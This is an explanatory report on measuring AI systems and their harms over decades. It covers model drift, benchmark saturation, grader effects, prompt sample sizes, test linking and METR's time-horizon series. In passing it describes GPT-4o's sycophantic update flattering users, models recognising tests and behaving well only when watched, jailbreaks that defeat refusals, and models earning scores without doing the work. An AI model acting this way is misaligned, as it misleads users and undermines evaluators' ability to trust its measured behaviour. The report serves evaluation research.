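# Measuring and disclosing the properties and harms of AI systems over decades

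## How long-term measurement differs from a single evaluation

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave and how often they fail. Developers, academic groups and government institutes mostly run these tests around the release of a new model, and most results describe one system at one time. Long-term measurement repeats measurements over years or decades to find out whether AI systems, and the harm they do, have changed. Statistical offices have long tracked prices this way, and health agencies have done the same for causes of death, but the practice is new for AI.

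### Models, systems, properties and harms

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of parameters and an architecture. The parameters, also called weights, are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The architecture is the design that fixes how a computer combines them with an input to produce an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, defines a model in this way. It defines an AI system as one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. The system prompt, a standing text of instructions that an operator supplies to the model, is therefore part of the system but not of the model, as is a database in which the system looks up facts.

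A Chinese court had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it when it convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers because parts they had added around the model had led it to produce the material. A test of the model alone could have missed the problem.

An evaluation tries to measure some property of a model or system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a model or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A behavioural tendency, or propensity, is what the system tends to do with its capabilities. For example, being able to write a working computer virus is a capability, while how often a model writes one when a stranger asks is a tendency. The report's glossary defines alignment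 as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Reliability is consistent performance of the intended function under the conditions the system was designed for. Measurement specialists call the property being measured the construct, and everything that produces the number (tasks, prompts, software, grader, scoring rule) the instrument.

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm here means injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Other definitions of an incident also include near misses, so a count of incidents means little unless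 the reader knows which definition was used.

### One test in 2026, one question in 2036

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 1,000 dangerous requests in 2026, and the model complies with 40, or 4%. The limit is 5%, so the model passes. In 2036 a parliamentary committee wants to know whether AI systems have become safer. A 2036 system, given a 2036 test, complies with 10 requests in 1,000, or 1%. The difference is three percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

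The committee still has no answer. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what a benchmark score depends on. In simplified form:

$$\text{score} = h(\theta,\ \text{test},\ \text{version},\ \text{protocol},\ \text{resources},\ \text{judge}) + \text{error}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's property of interest on the date of the test, and $h$ is the process that turns it into a score. The protocol is how the model is prompted or run as an agent, the resources are the computing power it may use, and the judge is the person or program that marks the answers. Two scores support a conclusion about $\theta$ only if the other terms stayed the same, or if someone knows how the changes affected the scores. All of these terms will probably change between 2026 and 2036.

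There is a way to pull them apart, which is to run the 2036 test on the 2026 model. If the old model now complies with 10 requests in 1,000, the whole fall came from the test. If it complies with 40, the fall belongs to the systems. If it complies with 25, half of the fall belongs to each. For anyone to do this, and to interpret the result, somebody must have kept:

- the old model's weights and architecture, with software that can still run them;
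- the rest of the old system, including its system prompt, filters, tools and settings;
- the original requests in their exact wording, with the number of attempts and the computing budget;
- the model's full answers, so that a later grader can mark them afresh;
- the marking rule, the identity of the grader and the definition of "dangerous";
- the date and an exact version label for everything above;
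- figures on how much people used the systems and what harm followed.

Analysts in 2036 can still compare an old system with a new one after the old system's weights are lost, as long as the requests it was given and its answers survive. They can give the new system the same requests and score both sets of answers by the same rule. If only the old score survives, they can compare very little.

The usage figures matter because a system's properties can improve while the harm it causes grows. If one system complies with 4% of one million dangerous requests a year, and a later one complies with 1% of ten million, the later system is safer per request. But it complies with 100,000 dangerous requests a year instead of 40,000, so it may cause more harm overall.

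The 2026 test was a snapshot evaluation, a test of one AI system at one time that was not designed for comparison with later tests. A series is a set of repeated measurements of the same property, made to compare earlier and later values, and each round is called a wave. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) draws nearly the same distinction by defining monitoring as measurement over time. Its example of a one-off exercise is Gender Shades, a 2018 project that found that commercial computer vision systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. The US standards agency NIST followed in 2019 with a study of more than a hundred face recognition systems. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to go further and produce such results continuously.

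### Five demands that a snapshot does not face

A single evaluation is finished once its result is published. People who measure AI systems over decades have to deal with systems that change, tests that become less useful over time, developers and models that adapt to those tests, access that can lapse, and records and institutions that may not outlast the people who started them.

An AI system can change substantially while its product name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. One update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day. Within a week, users of "GPT-4o" had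 encountered two models and at least three combinations of model and system prompt. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good because none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) estimates the rate of this kind of drift in an AI agent that conducts live job interviews, using human ratings of 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. Let $P_0$ be the variance of the reliability estimate just after a round of ratings, $q$ the variance that unexplained drift adds each week, and $D$ the size of a change that matters to the firm. The old ratings are no longer useful after $s = (D^2 - P_0)/q$ weeks. With $D$ set to the largest change observed around a software release, $s$ was about five weeks. Zhang and Esposito call this figure imprecise because a few abrupt shifts drive it, and other products may drift more slowly. But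 the firm's release log did not explain the drift, and keeping the same model name did not prevent it, because a vendor can change what it serves under that name.

Tests also become less useful over time, because models reach the top of the scale or the tasks leak into training data (contamination). *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that builds static benchmarks quickly and expects them to lose much of their use within months. Each replacement risks a break in the series, after which new values can't be directly compared with earlier ones.

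Graders change too, which can hide real improvement. Partway through Zhang and Esposito's study, a stricter reviewer joined and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the existing one. The new reviewer marked about half of each later batch, which by itself would lower the raw average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the raw trend went flat. Because both reviewers had scored some of the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference in severity and remove it. They then found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

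Companies and models can adapt to being measured, which is partly the purpose of measurement but also makes results harder to interpret. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that published rankings would push companies to compete on fairness, and IBM did update its systems after Gender Shades. But a company can also improve what is measured and little else. OpenAI trained its sycophantic update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings, among other things, to evaluate it with a small group of users, so a good result on those ratings was weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness). In the 2036 case, this would make even the rerun misleading if the new model recognised the new test and the old one did not. The old model would comply as freely as ever, the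 new one would behave well because it was being tested, and the difference would look like progress in safety.

Evaluators can lose access to a system even when everyone involved acts reasonably. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test what an ordinary customer can get, which works as long as the product is on sale. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026. The company retires older models because keeping them available is costly and complex, and it lists limits on research as one of the drawbacks. Information about systems can also become scarcer. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, estimates of the computing power used in training exist for all 35 systems with published weights but are missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026.

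Long-term measurement also has to outlast its founders. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this but suggested a further commitment that others could take over the task if the company ended. Measurements can also end when their sponsor stops running them. Amazon held an annual contest for warehouse robots from 2015 to 2017 and then stopped, leaving only three rounds of results. Whittlestone and Clark give this example and warn that projects tied to a single think tank or company lack the long-term stability of a mandated government function.

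### From government monitoring to an evaluation science

In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of Anthropic, treated the problem mainly as one of collecting data. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic figures to plan roads, but for AI they convened experts as the need arose, which was too slow. AI researchers were already producing usable data, so Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments track scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet, for image recognition, and SuperGLUE, for language, along with deployments and cases of harm. They wanted the core infrastructure to be publicly controlled. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would release harmful systems that governments had no tools to address, the information gap would widen and lead to hurried lawmaking, and private funding would shape measurement to serve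 commercial interests. The missing figures on training compute fit the prediction of a widening gap, at least for that quantity.

In 2025, Weidinger and colleagues, a group from AI companies and universities, argued that static benchmarks are a poor guide to how systems perform in use. They cited a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. They concluded from the history of car safety, aviation and medicine that metrics must apply to real-world performance, that evaluators must refine them repeatedly, and that the work needs lasting institutions. They also argued that developers should use the results of monitoring after release to improve the tests they run before release. If users often misunderstand AI-written code that runs correctly, for example, developers should start testing whether the code is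 readable.

Long-term measurement would cost more than a single evaluation. One run of HELM, a broad benchmark suite from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, plus 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips for the open ones. Repeating that every quarter for ten years would cost about $1.5 million in fees, not counting staff. Repeated refinement also makes scores harder to compare over time, a problem Weidinger and colleagues leave aside. They praise European regulators for widening the idea of a crashworthy car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. That change was surely right, but safety scores from before and after it measure different things.

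### Whether AI changes too fast

The main doubt about long-term measurement is that a series needs something to stay constant, and in AI nothing does. By 2036 the dangers may come from what systems do without being asked during weeks of work, and a record of how chatbots answered typed requests would then be accurate but irrelevant. Costa's project lends this doubt some support, since it began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of why that could not be done without strong extra assumptions. Costa does not call such forecasts impossible, but asks forecasters to treat the changing instruments as part of the claim.

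Older fields partly answer the doubt about whether measurements stay meaningful as the things measured change. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and the concept of temperature changed as the instruments improved, but measuring it was still useful. Cars changed a great deal between 1960 and 2012, yet the US road safety agency could estimate that safety measures had saved 613,501 lives in that period, because a road death in 1960 and one in 2012 are the same kind of event. This suggests that the doubt applies more to test scores than to counts of harm. These comparisons make measuring AI look somewhat easier than it is, since AI systems can adapt to the tests used on them, while water does not adapt to thermometers. Psychological harm from a chatbot is also much harder to count than road deaths.

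If systems tested on both the old and new versions of a test keep roughly the same order and spacing, the scale has survived the change. If they repeatedly do not, the sceptics are right about that property. So far such comparisons are weak. The two that Costa examined had seven and six systems in common, enough to detect a distortion of the scale of about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

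Long-term measurements can also be checked against outcomes outside the test. In Zhang and Esposito's study, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, while the adjusted reliability score rose. That is one product over a few months, but if a score and an outcome kept moving together like this for ten years, the score would be hard to dismiss. Agreement between independent programmes would be at least as strong a check, but there is little evidence of it. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 come from the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. The results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources (the inverse of 0.542, the sum of all the sources' squared shares).

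## Choosing what to track and how often

Some choices at the start of a measurement series are hard to undo, because later analysts can rarely run new tests on old systems. The founders have to guess what people will still want to know. They also have to decide which systems to test, how many prompts to use, when to test again and how to summarise the results.

### Properties that outlast a technology

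In 1937 Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather get national news from a daily newspaper or from the radio. Television had made the question obsolete by the 1950s, and the internet would have done the same to a version that included television. Smith (2005) gives this example in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, along with a 1940s question about racially integrated streetcars, and notes that it is no accident that both involve technology. If Gallup had asked a broader question, such as where people get news they trust, pollsters could still be asking it.

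Smith's first law is to keep the measure the same when measuring change. The second is to change the measure once it no longer measures the same thing. A 1930s plan to pay $200 a month to couples over 65 was very generous then but would be miserly now, so a poll question that kept the sum fixed would now measure opinion of a different policy. Smith expects the first law to be enough in most cases. Of ten basic background questions in the US General Social Survey, six stayed the same from 1972 to 2004.

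A named benchmark becomes outdated much like the radio question, because it is tied to particular tasks that models may soon master. A property such as "refuses dangerous requests" may stay useful for longer because it assumes less about the technology. It requires only a person who asks, a system able to help and a harm that others want to prevent. Evaluators can keep measuring this property even as they replace the prompts.

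A series called "refuses dangerous requests" has to define how hard the person asking tries to get an answer, because this can greatly change the result. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It directly answered 2% of them when asked plainly, and 100% when the questions were placed inside a popular jailbreak, a text written to get round a model's safeguards. "Refuses" is also too narrow, since a system may give a safe partial answer. "Gives material help towards serious harm" would probably stay useful for longer. Harm that a system does without being asked needs a separate property, such as how often it acts outside what its user authorised.

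Some lasting properties can be tracked without a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Their proposed measures include how researchers divide their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert human control. They concede that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. Smith similarly recommends that surveys use several questions, because some may stop working over the years.

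### A fixed core and rotating modules

The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, is designed to accommodate both of Smith's laws. It repeats a fixed set of questions, the replicating core, with the same wording from wave to wave. Topical modules cover new subjects, and most appear only once. According to *A Generation of Data*, a report on the survey's first thirty years, the core took 45 minutes of the interview and three kinds of module took 15 minutes each.

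The core of the GSS started small. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020) recount in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century* that the survey's founder, James Davis, proposed taking 34 questions from earlier national surveys so that researchers could see trends from the first year. According to Marsden and Smith's *Overview* (2016), the GSS had run about 116 topical modules by 2016, and some of their questions had moved into the core. The GSS deliberately adds questions slowly. NORC's *Call for Proposals to Add Questions to the 2026 GSS* limited each proposal to five questions and required pretesting and two rounds of review by the survey's board.

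The GSS also found a way to ask more questions without leaving gaps in its series. Smith, in *Repeated cross-sectional research*, explains that until 1987 many questions appeared in only two years out of three, with about 1,500 respondents each time. Since 1988 they have appeared in every wave, but only two-thirds of respondents answer each one. Three waves still yield about 3,000 answers per question (three times 1,000 instead of twice 1,500). A testing body that is short of money could likewise use fewer prompts in each wave instead of skipping waves.

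For AI, a core might cover whether a system helps with serious harm (both when asked plainly and when under attack), takes actions beyond what the user authorised, reports falsely on its own work, and performs consistently on easy tasks. Modules could take up newer concerns, such as how chatbots treat lonely teenagers, and a module that proved useful could join the core. Core tasks should depend as little as possible on how people use AI today. When the pandemic interfered with face-to-face interviews in 2020, the GSS had to change or drop core questions that relied on them. NORC's *The GSS Replicating Core* lists a vocabulary test and interviewers' observations of people's homes among those questions.

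### Which system to follow

The General Social Survey (GSS) draws a new sample of American adults each time, so it tracks a population rather than individuals. A series on AI systems can track several units, and each supports different conclusions.

| Unit followed | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with fixed settings | Have the test, the grader or the software changed? | Few people may still use the model |
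| A product name | What do users of this product get now? | The cause of a change is hard to identify |
| The best public system each year | How far has the technology on sale come? | The result depends on how one picks "the best" |
| A company | Is this developer becoming more careful, or more automated? | Much of the data is internal, and companies merge |

A model with fixed weights serves as a control. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the measurement has changed. Evaluators can estimate how much scores vary by chance by running the same model twice. When Chen and colleagues did this with opinion-poll questions, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than chance variation would explain.

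A product name can start to refer to a different model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) omits Gemini 3.5 Flash from its results because requests for it had started going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, before testing began. Such a switch is part of the data for someone studying what customers receive, but it ends the series for someone studying one model. Each result therefore needs a label that will still identify the exact system years later.

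The best public system can be hard to identify. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, did slightly worse on Kelly and colleagues' main measure than the company's mid-range model. Choosing the system with the highest score on a test and then publishing that score also overstates the system's performance, because the top score among many is partly luck. It's safer to write down the selection rule in advance and select on a different test from the one used for the published score.

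### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse. Chen and colleagues compared the versions that OpenAI had kept from March and June of that year:

| GPT-4 task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
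| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |

In the code task, the June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that made them fail. With the marks removed, its code was better than the March version's.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), a reply to the first version of the study, argues that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing a capability. Training gives a model its abilities, and companies then fine-tune it often, which affects whether it displays those abilities in response to a given prompt. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". Neither model could really tell whether a number was prime, so the June model had not lost that ability.

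Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test, and the figures in the table come from that revision. The revision does not settle the question, because its composites differ from those Narayanan and Kapoor used. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of composites in that range have such a factor. A model that checked for small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the revised test without being able to test for primes. The March model also gained most of its lead by acting on an instruction to reason step by step, which the June model did not follow. Without that instruction, the March model scored 59.6% and the June model 51.0%.

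Narayanan and Kapoor made the stronger case about capability, though they found no evidence of a loss, which doesn't prove there was none. They also granted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost ability would, since prompts and programs that used to work may stop working. The score for GPT-4's code fell when the answer was judged exactly as delivered, but rose after a fixed effort to bring out what the model could do. A long series can avoid a repeat of the dispute by recording both scores.

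### One try or many

Even with the system and the tasks fixed, the choice of statistic can change the picture. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran every question six times on 18 models. Single-try accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct. Their stricter measure is the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions, sixteen in all, are correct. For a question that a model got right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

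$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

The family's consistency score is the product of these chances over its four questions. If a model makes one mistake in a family's 24 attempts, its accuracy is 23/24, or 96%, but its consistency score is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%). The second gap could not have been calculated from the first. If Opus 5.5's mistakes had fallen at random, its consistency over 16 attempts would have been $0.912^{16}$, or about 23%. It did much better because its mistakes clustered on particular questions. A series should therefore keep the result of every attempt, so that later analysts can calculate statistics nobody thought of at the time.

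For harmful requests, the relevant figure may be the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a system complies with 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 1% lowers that chance only to 63%. Halving the average rate therefore helps much more against casual misuse than against a persistent attacker.

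Small methodological choices also affect scores. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowers Opus 5.5's consistency by 4.4 points. Setting GPT-6.2 Astra to low reasoning effort reduces its score from 92.4% to 74.3%. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

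### How many prompts a wave needs

Suppose a testing body wants to notice if the share of harmful responses falls from 2% to 1%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the fall if it is real. With separate sets of independent prompts, the number needed in each wave is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

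Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, and the $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the normal distribution for the chosen risk and power:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0196+0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Detecting a fall in harmful responses from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 prompts per wave, which would produce about 46 harmful responses in the first wave and 23 in the second. A core with three such properties would need about 7,000 prompts per system, which is a good reason to keep the core small. Chen and colleagues' 100 sensitive questions were enough to establish GPT-4's fall from 21% to 5%, but a fall from 2% to 1% on 100 questions is a difference of one answer. Measuring a system also takes more prompts as it improves. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 prompts, so a wave that was large enough in 2026 may be far too small in 2036.

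Related prompts carry less information than independent ones. If prompts come in families of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, the number needed rises by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

In Kelly and colleagues' study, $\rho$ was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. At those values, the required number of prompts rises from 2,300 to roughly 2,900 to 3,700 with families of four. With twenty rewordings of each request and $\rho = 0.2$, it rises to about 11,000. Results within a family may be more closely correlated for dangerous requests than for easy puzzles, so a testing body should estimate $\rho$ from its own pilot.

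Using the same prompts in both waves reduces the number needed. In the best case, where every prompt that produces harm in the second wave also did so in the first, about 780 prompts would be enough. However, reusing prompts gives developers more time to learn them.

### By the calendar or by release

The GSS ran almost every year until 1993, then switched to every two years in 1994 to save money. NSF, the US science funding agency, planned to spend $14 million to $16 million on the 2026 and 2028 waves. The wider spacing loses little information because, as University of Chicago Magazine reported, little meaningful change happens from one year to the next.

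AI products change quickly. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt to track ChatGPT, recorded its answers daily and monthly, and criticised studies that compared only a few fixed versions. Frequent testing helps only if it covers the right property. Chen and colleagues found large shifts on some tasks, but reported that *ChatLog* had found mostly shifts of under 5% on common benchmarks in the same year.

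Waves on fixed dates give evenly spaced results, and a company cannot postpone them by delaying a launch, but they can miss short episodes. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was live for about four days before the company began to withdraw it, so a test on one random day each quarter would have had about a 4% chance of catching it. Waves triggered by a release record every new model from its first day, but a trigger tied to new model names would also have missed that update, because the product was still called GPT-4o. Releases can also come too fast for full waves. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in July 2026 and published in November, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out between those dates, which is nearly one a week from just three companies.

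Yearly measurement on a fixed date suits the best public system and the company, while measurement at each release suits individual models. A product tracked by name needs a short test at intervals much shorter than the time drift takes to become large enough to matter, which was about five weeks for Zhang and Esposito's interview agent.

Testing more often produces more false alarms. A body that compares each week's results with the previous week's at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Lowering the significance level to 0.1% reduces that to about one in twenty years, but detecting a fall in a rate from 2% to 1% then takes about 5,000 independent prompts every week instead of 2,300.

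## Keeping results comparable when tests and models are replaced

Even a well-chosen test eventually stops distinguishing between the best models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 with questions on subjects from history to genetics, was useful for about five years. Lee (2026) traces its scores over that time in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-2 got 32.4% right, where guessing would give 25%, and GPT-3 got 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so the differences between them could be due to chance, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

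Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped to write a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model in early 2025 scored 13.4%. The score was low because the test was harder, not because AI had got worse. If one model scores 90.2% on MMLU and another scores 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, nobody can work out how far apart the models are until someone links the two tests.

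### A scale that does not depend on one test

Educational testers met this problem long ago, because they wanted to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the task. In its two-parameter form:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a model completes a task, $\theta$ is the model's ability, and $b$ is the task's difficulty, measured in the same units as ability. The discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the probability of success rises with ability. The notation $\exp(x)$ means $e^x$, where $e$ is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time when $a=1$ and 88% of the time when $a=2$.

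An easy test stops being useful because each attempt adds little information about $\theta$. That information is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when $P$ is 0.5. If a model solves tasks 99% of the time, evaluators need about 25 of them to learn as much about its ability as from one task it solves half the time.

The formula depends only on the difference between $\theta$ and $b$. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. If evaluators calibrate two tests separately, a model at 1.1 on one may be better or worse than a model at 1.1 on the other. Placing both sets of results on one scale is called linking.

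### Four ways to bridge a change of test

The classic method uses anchor items, tasks that evaluators keep unchanged in both versions of a test. Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. The tasks are identical, so the gap of 0.7 comes from the scales. Adding 0.7 to a value on the new scale converts it to the old one, so a model at 1.1 on the new scale is at 1.8 on the old one.

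This assumes that a unit is the same size on both scales. If the anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the old scale and 1.0 on the new one, each new unit equals 1.2 old ones. The same model's score on the old scale is then $0.4 + 1.2 \times (1.1 + 0.3) = 2.08$.

A single bad anchor can distort the link between the old and new tests. Suppose there are ten anchors, and the answer to one leaks into training data, which makes it two units easier for the newer models. The anchors' average difficulty on the new test drops to −0.5, the correction rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and every model's score on the new test rises by 0.2 although no model has improved. Evaluators can catch this by calculating the correction from each anchor separately. Nine would give about 0.7, and the leaked one would give 2.7.

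If two tests have no tasks in common, evaluators can run both on the same models, which then serve as the anchors. They have to run the new test on old models before companies withdraw them, and the old test on new models before models become good enough to get every task right. Keeping retired models available would make it much easier to run new tests on them.

Evaluators can also re-estimate old values under the new method. If only the analysis changed, they can recalculate everything from stored results, but if the tasks changed, they need the old model.

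When no method links the old and new tests well enough, analysts should declare a break in the series. They should end the old series, start a new one under a different label, and not join the two with a line. A break is the right choice if the models common to both tests change order, if the property itself has been redefined, or if the link's uncertainty is larger than the change people want to detect. Analysts can still study change within each series. A bad link is worse than a break because it adds a jump that later readers will mistake for a real event.

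### How small errors build up

Every link has some error because it is estimated from a limited number of tasks and models. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the total standard error after $k$ links is $0.1\sqrt{k}$. For twenty links, that is about 0.45.

Whether an error of 0.45 matters depends on how fast the models improve. If ability rises by 0.1 per version, the total rise after twenty links is 2.0, more than four times the error. If it rises by only 0.03, the total is 0.6, about 1.3 times the error, and chance could well explain it. The error therefore matters most for properties that change slowly, as honesty may.

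Errors in the same direction are worse because they add up. If some anchors leak between every pair of versions and each link overstates the newer models by 0.1, then after twenty links the series overstates the newest models by 2.0, and the error looks the same as steady progress.

The best protection is to link a new version directly to an early one from time to time. A direct link with a standard error of 0.2 would be more precise than the whole chain of twenty links, and combining the two would reduce the error to about 0.18. If the two disagreed by much more than chance allows, evaluators would know that the links in the chain had been biased in the same direction. Direct links are difficult in AI because today's best models solve nearly all the early tasks, so their results on those tasks provide almost no information. Evaluators may have to use models of middling ability that can do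 some of the tasks in both versions.

### METR moves from version 1.0 to 1.1

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known long series in AI evaluation. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempted tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, under which one hour and four hours average to two. It runs each model several times on every task, and fits a curve that METR gives in this form:

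$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(\log h-\log t))}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response formula again, with $\log h$ as the ability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people on the task instead of estimating it from the models' results, so in principle it can place any new task on the scale without anchor items.

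In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the March 2025 suite, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally revised or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could easily earn the score without doing the work.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
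| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It ran the new tasks on an early GPT-4 and o1-preview shortly before they became unavailable.

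Expressing results as time horizons did not make the two versions of the test suite interchangeable. Moving to the new suite lowered the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57% and that of the March 2023 version by 35%, but raised the estimates for five models from 2025 by 7% to 55%. Because the changes went in opposite directions, no single correction could convert the old values into the new ones. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was about 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old suite and about 91 times on the new one.

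That stretching changes the estimated speed of progress. Horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year if the doubling time is 165 days, and 6.9-fold if it is 131 days. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. This agreement is weaker than it looks because METR had to use the version 1.0 estimates for the three oldest models in both calculations.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new series measures a slightly different quantity. This is a small break in the series, and METR handled it better than most would have. Its results page shows both versions and dates each change, and it published the data for both. By METR's counts, 102 tasks went into the new version unchanged. Anyone could re-estimate the models on those tasks alone, which would help separate the effect of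 the new tasks from the effect of fresh runs. The 14 models common to both versions are a small number for checking the scale itself, since Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion takes 23 to 31 models.

A correction two months later was much simpler because METR had kept every result and could recalculate without rerunning any models. METR found that a leftover term in its fitting software had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

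### The suite runs out of hard tasks

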